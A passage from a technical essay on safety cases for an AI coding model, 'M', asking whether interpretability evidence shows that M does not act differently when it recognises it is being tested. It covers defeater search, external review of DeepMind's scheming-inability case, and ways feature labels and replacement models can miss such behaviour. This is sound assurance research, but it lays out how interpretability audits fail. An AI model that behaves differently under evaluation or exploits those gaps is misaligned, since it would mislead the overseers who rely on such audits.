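| The agent reported that, in the graphs for the audited tasks, no feature with a label about tests influenced M's answers. (Measured claim) | None beyond the report being the right document |
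| In those graphs, no feature with a label about tests influenced M's answers. | Agent link: the agent searched adequately and reported correctly |
| In those graphs, no feature that represents tests influenced M's answers. | Label link: every feature in M that represents tests has a label that says so |
| M's answers on the audited tasks do not depend on whether M represents the task as a test. (Useful claim) | Model link: the graphs show all the influences that exist in M |

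The scope sideclaim, that audited tasks resemble customers' tasks, belongs one step higher, where the developer draws a conclusion about deployment.

Each step is now deductive, which shows how much the sideclaims must establish. The label link covers even features that the transcoders failed to extract, which have no label, and the model link covers influences through the attention patterns. Anyone can attach a credible defeater to either sideclaim today, which would leave the useful claim unsupported.

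The model link also depends on a simplification. *Understanding* (2026) connects Assurance 2.0 with the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", which are idealizations that are not strictly true but aid understanding. A replacement model fits this description well. The paper suggests that sideclaims can justify such falsehoods, and that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly. For M, the developer would have to argue that the differences between M and its replacement do not matter for *this* claim, which is more specific than arguing that the replacement is good.

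Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls. They hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works. The developer is using the interpreting agent because that understanding of M is missing, so the agent's report alone is unlikely to meet the standard. The developer can look for other evidence, accept the remaining doubts if the risk is small, or make a weaker claim about labeled features in the graphs. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the audit is a good guide to what M will do for customers.

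### A separate argument for confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed the older design in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They complained that safety arguments had become rambling. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, so readers could not easily tell which parts dealt with a hazard and which were there to build trust in the other parts.

Hawkins and colleagues therefore divide the case in two. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and it explains how the developers deal with each hazard. The confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. Small black rectangles on the links of the safety argument, called assurance claim points, show where the two connect. There are three kinds of link to mark:

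- An *asserted inference* takes the reader from subclaims to the claim above them.
- An *asserted context* brings in background information, such as a list of hazards, and treats it as right for this argument.
- An *asserted solution* offers a piece of evidence as enough to support a claim.

At each point, the developers give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and argue that the remaining gaps are acceptable. They argue separately that the evidence is trustworthy (free from flaws) and that it is appropriate to the claim. Most steps in this design are inductive. Developers need sufficient confidence in a step, rather than the guarantee that Assurance 2.0 requires.

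A gap can be acceptable if significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument would hold even if it did. In an insulin pump example, the safety argument relies on the design documents. One worry is that a word processor might have corrupted them. The developers answer that nobody has reported such faults in the program, and that tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong document anyway.

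The answer about testing is much better than the answer about reports, because a lack of reports means little unless somebody would have noticed the fault and reported it. At QNX, the programmers knew of a problem for some time without reporting it. Hawkins himself later put more weight on searching for problems. His method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) has developers look for ways the system may not be safe, partly to counter confirmation bias.

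### The running example with a confidence argument

In this design, the safety argument about M contains only the useful claim and, directly beneath it, the agent's report. It does not include the measured claim as a claim, because that claim is about what the agent wrote, not about M. A rectangle on the link between the useful claim and the report points to the confidence argument, where the developer has to defend everything that Assurance 2.0 spreads over three steps.

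The developer could give both kinds of answer to the doubt that a test feature might have a misleading label. Engineers searched for mislabeled test features and found none, which makes counter-evidence less likely. They also removed the signs of a test from the audited tasks, and M's answers stayed the same. That experiment doesn't use the labels, so the claim would keep some support even if the labels were bad. A confidence argument has an obvious place to record this kind of backup.

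The next table shows where seven possible doubts would go in each design.

| Doubt | Assurance 2.0 | Confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| The attached report is about a different model | Measured claim | Evidence: trustworthy? |
| The agent cited graphs it never built | Agent link | Evidence: trustworthy? |
| The agent stopped before it had examined every task | Agent link | Evidence: trustworthy? |
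| A test feature has the label "numbered instructions" | Label link | Evidence: appropriate? |
| The transcoders never extracted a test feature | Label link | Evidence: appropriate? |
| A test feature influenced an answer by changing the attention patterns | Model link | Evidence: appropriate? |
| Customers' tasks are unlike the audited ones | Scope sideclaim | Context |

Five of the seven doubts lie between the measured claim and the useful one. The exact number means little because another analyst could divide the doubts differently, a problem Baconian scores also have. But most of the doubts would still lie there, because the measured claim is so limited that hardly anything can make it false. Even if a report is fabricated, it is still true that the agent made it.

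Hawkins and colleagues observe that it is generally easier to argue that evidence is sound than that it is appropriate. The same seems likely here, because a developer can check many of the doubts about trustworthiness against the agent's logs, while the doubts about labels and missing influences need experiments on M.

### What a reader sees, and what can be overlooked

In Assurance 2.0 an open doubt is hard to miss because it makes the top claim unsupported, and a reader can trace the problem to its cause. A confidence argument has no such rule. If the developer's argument for trusting the agent's report fails, the diagram of the safety argument need not change, and a reader who looks only at that diagram will see a claim about M with a report beneath it. This is close to the arrangement that Feakins and colleagues criticised in a published AI safety case, except that the rectangle shows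 the reader where to look for the missing reasoning.

Separate confidence arguments have the advantage for doubts that nobody has raised. Assurance 2.0 treats a step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over having assessors tick each step they approve, because a defeater can record *why* a step is unsound. As a result, a step that three experts examined and accepted can look the same as a step nobody examined. In the 2011 design, each assertion is supposed to have its own confidence argument, so a rectangle without one is a visible omission.

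That protection weakens as a case grows. Hawkins and colleagues admit that it may be impractical to cover every assertion in a large safety argument, and suggest prioritizing those that matter most for reducing risk. Their illustration marks ten points on two levels of the pump argument but works through only one in detail. Confidence in the safety claim may also be misplaced if two readers understand a context differently. Graydon, one of the four people who proposed the design, warns in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that definitions of the context element in the notation they used conflict with the guidance for building such arguments.

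Hawkins and colleagues want developers of confidence arguments to check whether several lines of argument share the same weakness. This matters particularly for AI interpreters because if one language model wrote the labels, ran the search and reviewed the result, three apparently separate reasons for trusting the claim about M could fail together. In the Assurance 2.0 version, the agent link and the label link are separate sideclaims, and the diagram doesn't show that both depend on the same model, so someone would have to notice this and attach a defeater.

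Developers also have to decide how much of this history to show an assessor. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On that view, assessors should get the finished argument without the old objections. Others want to see whether the developers had already considered their questions. The software can show or hide the defeaters. For a machine-performed step, showing them seems wiser, because an assessor who sees only the finished argument cannot tell whether anyone looked for a mislabeled test feature.

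A developer could combine the designs by going through M's argument link by link, as Hawkins and colleagues require, and recording at each link either a defeater or the name of the person who looked for one. The record would show which links nobody had examined. The person would still need a way to decide what to look for. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the systematic search for defeaters to hazard analysis and leave it to separate work.

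## Methods for finding the defeaters of a step

A team can search a safety case for defeaters one link of the argument at a time, using a method that chemical engineers have used to look for hazards since the 1960s. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant one pipe at a time and applies a fixed list of guide words to each. "No", "more" and "reverse" make the team ask what would happen if nothing flowed through the pipe, if too much did, or if the flow reversed. The words are crude, but a team that applies all of them to every pipe will ask questions it would otherwise have thought too silly to raise.

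### Guide words for the label link

Four guide words give these questions about the label link, the claim that every test feature in M has a label that says so:

| Guide word | Questions |
|---|---|
| Missing | Does M represent tests in some way that the transcoders never turned into a feature? Did the interpreter leave any features without a label? |
| Too broad | Does a test feature have a label so general, such as "formal wording", that a search for tests would pass over it? |
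| Reversed | Does M have a feature for "this is a real customer", so that the *absence* of activity signals a test? |
| Out of range | Did the interpreter write the labels from short passages, although the audited tasks are long coding sessions in which features may behave differently? |

"Reversed" exposes a gap in the developer's evidence. The engineers compared prompts with and without a sign of a test, but listed only the features that were active when the sign was present. A customer feature is active when the sign is absent, so it could never get onto their list, however many prompts they wrote. They can fix this by listing features whose activity changes in either direction. None of the five doubts they had already recorded would have led them to this gap.

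The same words apply to the other links. Applying "reversed" to the model link means asking whether a test feature could suppress an answer instead of promoting it, and whether the graphs would show that. Applying "out of range" to the agent link means asking whether the agent's tools returned only the beginning of a long answer.

Guide words only vary what is already in a claim. A team could apply all four words to all three links and still miss a weakness the links share, such as their dependence on one language model.

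### Checklists and pre-mortems

A checklist lets reviewers look for mistakes that other people have made. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist of 19 questions, written for the claim that a model could not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The questions cover fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases.

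Some of the questions are not much use. For example, a team can confirm that it has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable without finding anything. The question about equivocation, which is whether the key terms keep the same meaning throughout the case, is much better. In a case about a coding model, the meaning of "test" changes, because it can also mean a unit test, a small program that checks whether other code works. M deals with unit tests constantly. Suppose the feature that represents audits is labeled "running tests". The reader would approve this label because it mentions tests, and the agent might then discard the feature because it seems to be about unit tests.

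In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the safety case has already failed, and each member writes down the most likely reason before hearing anyone else's. For example, the team might imagine that six months after release, M is writing careless code for customers, which it never did in the audit. One member might suggest that customers' sessions last for hours while the audited tasks took minutes, and another that the developer retrained M after the agent had finished its work. Because a pre-mortem starts from the failure, it can lead the team to question any part of the argument, including assumptions nobody had written down.

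### Opponents, in stages

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that good intentions will remove this bias. They propose dividing the work as in a criminal trial, with the developers making the strongest argument they can and other people assigned to refute it.

The search for defeaters widens in stages. Before the work starts, the organisation picks a team from several professions. The team holds regular sessions to attack its own argument, using checklists, pre-mortems and suggestions from language models. Next, the organisation appoints experts who had no part in building the case to examine it. Finally, outsiders such as evaluation companies, government agencies and independent researchers examine it too. The case is revised after each round, and any doubt that nobody can readily resolve is recorded as a residual doubt.

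According to Barrett and colleagues, the opposing biases cancel or largely correct each other. That seems optimistic, because it depends on the opponents having comparable skill, time and access. The stages also don't specify who decides whether the developers have answered an objection, as a judge would in a trial.

They cite a missile defence system as evidence that outsiders help. External reviewers discovered that it could launch by accident, and someone involved in the review thought they found the problem partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is a single anecdote, but a review of a published AI safety case provides more detail.

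### What outsiders found in DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, whose lead author is the same Barrett, lists 20 defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind had already noted ten of them. Among the ten it had not noted were these:

- The top claim rules out severe harm of every kind from a misaligned model, while the argument is only about scheming.
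- A model with little awareness of its situation could still do harm if its prompts or leaked credentials supplied what it needed to know.
- The stealth evaluations mostly tested the model alone, although a deployed model also has tools, memory and software that can chain harmless-looking actions together.
- The tests of situational awareness were narrow. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file.

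Four of the ten new doubts concern the top claim or the claim directly beneath it, while all ten that DeepMind had noted concern claims further down. This pattern would be expected if people who design an argument question its evidence more readily than its overall structure, but a single case can't establish that they do.

Finding a defeater does not establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind raised ten doubts itself, but it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind considered them acceptable.

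The reviewers each read the case alone before discussing it, so that they would not all focus on the same faults. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that some part of the original case fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues had recommended this method in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) and held two workshops where experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

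One of the counter-cases is that a behavioural test shows only what a model did, so it cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind had not used interpretability methods to look inside the model. An AI interpreter could help answer that objection, but its report would then need its own search for defeaters.

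At the end of the project, the reviewers reread the doubts they had written down after their first reading and found a few significant ones that they had never developed in six weeks of structured analysis. One was that DeepMind's argument treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly capable of it. Reviewers who use structured methods can therefore lose doubts as well as find them, and rereading the early notes is a quick way to recover some.

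### Language models as opponents

Eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater, and *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* gave this as a reason to use language models. For *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Torin Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 propose defeaters for nine fragments of two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. GPT-4 produced 172 defeaters, about 19 per fragment. Two reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, located it and explained why it mattered.

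Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the marks in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. In both cases, each of the two reviewers gave the top mark, meaning specific and reasonable, to between 67% and 73% of the explanations, and gave no more than two zeros. But the totals imply that only about half the explanations got the top mark from both reviewers. On the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 explanations, which is no better than chance given how often each reviewer gave each mark.

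These figures don't measure hit rates or false-alarm rates, because a doubt can be specific and reasonable and still turn out to be baseless when someone investigates it, and the marks don't cover the doubts that GPT-4 missed. To measure hits, researchers would have to give the model a case whose flaws they already knew. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably write better defeaters, but that alone would not make the reviewers agree about what a good defeater is.

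One open defeater is enough to block the top claim in Assurance 2.0, so a team given 19 suggestions for each fragment could spend a long time clearing false alarms. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the marking automatically, and they present it as more consistent and less subjective than the reviewers. They tested it on 92 defeaters, almost all of which the reviewers had disagreed about, and their preferred version gave the top mark to 86 of the explanations. That version approves too many suggestions for a team to use it to weed out the weak ones.

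They also report Graydon's 2025 objection that people in this field had begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failures of the system as well as for flaws in the argument. Some of GPT-4's defeaters concern the system, such as the claim that the collider depends entirely on its beam loss monitors and would be at risk if they failed. Engineers should consider that risk, but hazard analysis is the better place to do it, and a general search for defeaters may not be an adequate substitute.

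For M, language models are most useful early in the search, when the team wants many suggestions and can discard most of them. The developer should use a different model from the one that wrote the labels, because a model that mislabeled a test feature as "numbered instructions" may well repeat the mistake when it checks the label.

### Writing a defeater down

Many published defeaters are too vague to investigate. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They surveyed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. For example, the record should include the expertise of whoever raised the doubt, any reasons for dismissing it, and the events that should make the team revisit it. Their proposed card arranges this information under what, why, who, when, where and how.

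A short card for a mislabeled feature in M might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open. Undercutting defeater, version 1 |
| What | The feature labeled "numbered instructions" may represent tests. This threatens the label link. |
| Why | Most of the test tasks in the sample arrived as numbered instructions, so the label would predict the feature's activity well even if it were wrong. A single missed test feature could make the agent's negative finding false. |
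| Who | An engineer with experience of feature labeling raised the doubt. A language model wrote the label. |
| When | The engineer noticed it while reviewing labels. The team should check again whenever it retrains M or the transcoders. |
| Where | One transcoder feature, on audited coding tasks |
| How | Try numbered instructions unrelated to tests, and tests without numbered instructions. If the label is wrong, correct it and run the agent's search again. Other features may have the same fault. |

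The last sentence of the card matters most, because correcting one label would close this card without addressing the cause of the mistake. The team should open another card for how the interpreter chose its sample.

Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on a small drone and on a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations. The drone's safety case relied on the assumption that several sensors would back each other up, but the card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. The card also makes it easy to see that a repair is unfinished, because the description lists blocked views and radar clutter among the causes, while the main remedy is to stop the camera from pointing near the sun.

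They filled in these cards themselves and left user trials to future work. The case studies therefore show that the card format can hold the information, but not that other teams would find more defeaters with it or resolve them better. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out the serious doubts and documents the trivial ones thoroughly. The cards cannot prevent this, because the team decides which ones to write.

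### How complete is the list?

No search can guarantee that it has found every defeater. In an older field such as aviation, engineers have learned of most defeaters from decades of accidents. Feature labeling has no such history, so the possibility of an unlisted defeater deserves more weight here.

A developer can still show that the search was thorough by recording who examined each link, what they knew about the subject, which methods they used and how long they spent. The record should include the doubts they rejected, with reasons, since a list of only the defeaters found could come from a careless search. It should also include when the last new doubt was found. If the final round of outside review produced ten new defeaters, the team has little reason to think that none remain.

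Two groups that search independently can learn something from how far their lists overlap. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the groups find n₁ and n₂ doubts, and m doubts are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one group finds 12 doubts about the label link and the other finds 10. If both groups found eight of the same doubts, the estimated total is 15, and together they have found 14 of them. If they share only four, the estimated total rises to 30, and they have found 18.

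The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. Groups with the same training, or with help from the same language model, will tend to miss the same doubts, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how finely each group divides its doubts. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the search is finished, but a small one is a good reason to keep looking, provided somebody has first matched up doubts that differ only in wording. The DeepMind review isn't suitable for this calculation because the reviewers had read DeepMind's doubts before compiling their own list.

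Planting faults tests the searchers more directly. An engineer could give wrong labels to ten features whose meaning is well established, without telling the searchers, and count how many of the ten they report. Their complaints about labels known to be right would give a false-alarm rate. The same test would work if the searcher were a language model. The engineer can only plant faults they have thought of, so planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

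The case should record the remaining doubt separately. In Assurance 2.0, the developers could attach a defeater to each link, worded "there is a credible doubt about this link that nobody has listed", so that readers can see where the search was weakest. The developers can never refute such a defeater, and leaving it open would permanently block the top claim. If the risk is small enough, they can accept it as a residual doubt and attach the record of the search as justification. But the result for the top claim is then the same however long they searched.

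A pattern from the 2021 templates shows how listed and unlisted doubts differ. The developer states a claim with some confidence c₁, works out how much extra doubt the defeaters create, and restates the claim with a revised confidence c₂. A sideclaim has to justify how the developer combined c₁ with the extra doubt. When the team has dealt with a listed doubt well enough, c₂ is effectively equal to c₁. Nobody can deal with an unlisted doubt in that way, so c₂ should stay below c₁. Bloomfield and colleagues call the method of calculating how far below "very much a research topic".

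Someone must then decide whether to deploy M with that doubt in the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. They also treat "felt unease" as a way to discover defeaters. A manager who feels uneasy about a link can attach a defeater to it, because Assurance 2.0 accepts even vaguely worded ones.

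## Doubts about feature labels

The label link in the case for M is the claim that every feature representing a test is labeled as such. A language model wrote those labels, and researchers have measured several kinds of error in such labels. Most of the measurements come from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce the activations at one point in a model instead of imitating a layer's computation. Researchers call a full set of features a dictionary.

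### How a language model writes and scores a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researchers ran a model on ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked what the passages had in common. A million labels cost about $200. Because each passage is so short, the labelling model could mislabel a feature in M that responds to the overall look of a long audit task.

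The first automated scoring method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from the label alone. Later methods ask a scoring model for other things:

| Score | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The scorer predicts the feature's strength at each token, and researchers correlate this with the real strengths | Mistakes about inactive text, if the test uses only active passages |
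| Detection | The scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature | The wrong token in the right passage |
| Fuzzing | The scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | The wrong context for the right token |
| Generation | A model writes passages to fit the label, and researchers check whether they activate the feature | Labels that are too narrow |
| Intervention | Researchers amplify the feature, and the scorer judges whether the resulting text fits the label | Mistakes about what triggers the feature |

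AI scorers now agree well with people (in *C²R*, 2026, GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time), but a feature's score also depends heavily on which passages the scorer sees. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features again on new passages from the same collection of text. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, was at most 0.35 for every score they tried. The usual minimum for moderate reliability is 0.5. The average over all features changed much less, so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice the problem.

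A label's score from a single draw is open to an undermining defeater because the measurement is unreliable. The developer can remove this doubt by scoring the label on several draws and checking that the scores agree.

Even a reliable score would not show that a label is good. For *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers each judged about a hundred features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by hand. A classifier then extended each researcher's judgements to a full set of 16,384 features. Only 45% to 51% of the features were classed as well explained. In another 43% to 46%, the passages had no coherent pattern for a label to describe, and in 5% to 9% the labelling models had missed a pattern. These shares are rough, because the classifier's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful reference set. On that reference set, a rule that used only scores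 accepted the labels of 58% of the incoherent features.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature as concerning web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that tests labels on new sentences. The agent tried "won't" and "don't" on a feature labeled as detecting English negative contractions, and neither activated it. Both examples were selected to demonstrate a better labeling method, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

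A finding like this rebuts the label but only undercuts the claim about M, and many wrong labels would not mislead the agent. For a feature that is active on every kind of exam, the label "mathematics exams" is too narrow, but an agent searching for tests would still find the feature. The label "formal wording" is too broad, and the same search would miss it. General accuracy scores don't distinguish these two mistakes.

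*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that generating new passages exposes labels that are too broad, and that asking a model to recognise known active passages exposes labels that are too narrow. The developer should run both and use near misses as the inactive passages. For example, the label "formal wording" would easily separate audit tasks from random web pages but would fail on formal documents unrelated to tests.

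### Labels that fit only strong activations

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly were specific but fitted its weaker activations less well. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths helped, though some of the resulting labels were too broad to be useful.

Scoring a feature label only on the passages where the feature is strongest leaves room for an undercutting defeater. Suppose a test feature in M is strongest on school exams, most of which are numbered lists, and weaker on coding audits. The label "numbered instructions" could fit every strong passage and correctly receive a high score on them, but that score would not show whether the label fits the weaker activity that matters in the audit.

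Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, test for this by asking a model to rank three passages by activation strength, given only the feature's label. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the model got the whole order right a little over 60% of the time, so labels contain information about strength but leave out a good deal. In a separate check on 80 artificial features, they compared each correct label with one that swapped the high and middle activations. Their test ranked the correct label higher for all 80 features, while scores based only on whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

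To remove the doubt for M, the developer would have to test the labels on passages where the features are about as active as they were on the audited tasks.

### Features with several meanings

Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. The label mentions only Socrates. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a scorer can get full marks by predicting that the feature is never active.

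In this example, the agent working on M infers that a feature does not represent tests because its label does not include them. The label is true but omits the feature's second meaning, which undercuts that inference.

Researchers originally replaced neurons with features because a single neuron can have several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL that responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, and gives each meaning its own description. Sparse dictionaries reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Zhang and Wang found that the labels of the features contributing most to a model's activations did worse on their ordering test, at 61.8% against 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, but these features make up the largest part of what the dictionary represents.

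In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) look for a feature's separate meanings by examining what made it active. They record which earlier features and attention heads contributed in each passage, group passages with similar causes, and label each group separately. The developer could do this with passages from the audit. If every group for a feature concerned numbered instructions, there would be much less reason to suspect a hidden second meaning.

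### Labels that describe the trigger but not the effect

A label written from activating passages describes what makes a feature active, which can be a poor guide to the feature's effects. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the neurons Bills and colleagues had labeled lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues later measured the gap for dictionary features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They amplified a feature and asked a judge, given only the feature's label, which of three sets of texts had resulted. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on triggers, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also compared descriptions of triggers and effects for 100 features by hand. The two were similar in 41% of cases and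 unrelated in 13%, and in the rest one broadened or complemented the other. One feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted the concept of war, as in "bidding war".

For M, this doubt undercuts the step from a feature's label to its role in an answer. A feature labeled "assert statements" might make M more likely to treat the task as an evaluation, but the agent would see the feature in its graphs and pass over it because of its label.

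A developer can check a feature's label by changing the feature and observing the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this with groups of labeled features. In prompts asking for the capital of the state containing a certain city, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. The same method worked on only 18.9% of pairs when the question was about painters. Labels can predict effects well, but success on one subject doesn't guarantee success on another. The developer would therefore have to run the experiment on features related to tests.

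### Concepts with no feature of their own

All the doubts so far assume that the dictionary contains a test feature. If M represents tests but the dictionary has no such feature, that rebuts the label link and undercuts the claim about M's answers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data in which they knew all the true features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Features in real models may be easier or harder to recover, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features behind them.

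A concept can also have a feature that misses some of its instances. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one activates in its place, so a "math" feature might not activate on algebra. A researcher in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", except "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label looked fine until the researcher compared the two.

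In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps by having a language model write passages similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people could not distinguish most of the passages that failed to activate a feature from its original activating passages, so the failures were usually due to the feature. The study excluded rare features, and the average feature had more gaps in larger dictionaries. M could easily have an "evaluation" feature that does not activate on coding evaluations.

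Some features never get a usable label because the collected text did not activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found prompts that activated some of the features Neuronpedia listed as never active, including 62% of those in one part of Gemma 2 2B and 9% in another. In *Follow the Features* (2026), only one of the four most important features had both a label and recorded passages, and the passages did not clearly fit the label. An agent that searches M by label should therefore report every unlabeled feature that influenced an answer.

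A concept may also be spread across features with unrelated labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) selected features that distinguish high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones. The features' labels were mostly about numbers and code, so a search for labels about quality would have missed most of these features. The labels may still be right, since a feature for numbers could be more active on good summaries without representing quality.

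The best check for a missing feature does not use the dictionary. Engineers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from M's raw activations whether a task is a test. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence because it shows only that the information is present, so the engineers would then have to remove the direction the probe found and see whether M's answers change. If they don't, the doubt is smaller, but some remains because M could represent tests in a way that a simple probe cannot read.

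### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose 50 features in M bear on tests, and the agent has a 10% chance of missing each one because of a bad label. The average accuracy is 90%, which sounds good. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one feature is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

With fifty features, the agent would miss five on average. To have a 95% chance of missing none, it would need a miss rate of about 0.1% per feature. Fifty is a realistic number. For one short prompt about the capital of Texas, Birardi and Paulo's method sorted 458 features into eight groups, an average of about 57 per group.

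So the label link is almost certainly false as worded. Whether this matters for the claim about M depends on how the features affect M's answers. The next table gives the chance that, if M's answers do depend on tests, bad labels hide this from the agent.

| Which features influence the answers | How the labels fail | Chance that the agent overlooks the influence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 50 | Independently | 10% |
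| All 50, on every task | Independently | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| All 50, on every task | All together | 10% |
| Each of the 50, on its own kind of task | Independently | 99.5% for at least one kind of task |

If only one of the 50 features carries the behaviour, the agent could find the other 49, correctly report that none of them influenced an answer, and still be wrong about M. If the features are redundant, finding any one of them reveals the influence, so a few bad labels do little harm. But redundancy protects the developer only if errors in the labels are independent. If one model wrote all the labels from the same kind of passage, it could have mislabelled all 50 features in the same way.

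The last row applies if the developer uses the agent to clear tasks one kind at a time, or switches off the test features the agent found and then claims that none are left.

Some evidence suggests redundancy among features. For the prompt about Texas, a human had picked out 21 features in five groups. When Birardi and Paulo used these to redirect the model's answers from 49 other states, they succeeded 38 times, compared with 40 for the much larger automatic grouping. However, they amplified the features strongly, so the result shows that a small group can carry a concept but not that the model normally relies on so few.

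Zhang and Wang describe two features that looked like duplicates but could not replace each other. Both pushed a model's output in nearly the same direction, but one was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. If M's test features are divided up like this, missing one leaves a whole kind of task unexamined.

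The share of known test features that the agent's search misses is a more useful measure than average accuracy. The engineers can estimate this share with features whose activity changes when they add or remove the signs of a test. But even if the search found all 50 of 50 such features, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 known test features with no misses, and M is unlikely to have that many. The developer would learn more by switching off every feature that responds to the signs of a test, whatever its label, and checking whether M's answers change.

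## Doubts about replacement models

The model link in the case for M is the claim that the attribution graphs show the influences in M. The graphs come from a replacement model, so even if every feature had the right label, they would describe M only if M and its replacement reached their answers by the same steps. If the steps differ, the agent's finding that no test feature influenced the replacement's answers is no reason to believe the same of M.

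### Why the match on one prompt is perfect

A transcoder's estimate of an MLP's output is never exact. In a *full* replacement model, nothing corrects the error, so the next layer receives a slightly wrong input. That layer's transcoder adds its own error, and its inputs also differ from those it was trained on. The errors can build up from layer to layer.

A *local* replacement model avoids this on one chosen prompt, because researchers add back the error e = y − ŷ that they recorded at every layer and position. Each layer passes on ŷ + e, which equals y. With attention also frozen, every layer receives exactly the same input as in the original model.

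The local replacement model would give the right output even if its transcoder always produced zero and no features were active, because the error term e would then equal the original output y. A perfect match on one prompt is therefore no evidence of faithfulness.

In an attribution graph, each recorded error appears as an error node. Edges lead out of it but none lead in, because nobody has explained how the model produced that part of the activations. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refuses a malware request written in jumbled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the jumbled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. If M's representation of a test passes through an error node, the agent will find no label there.

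### How much of the graph the features explain

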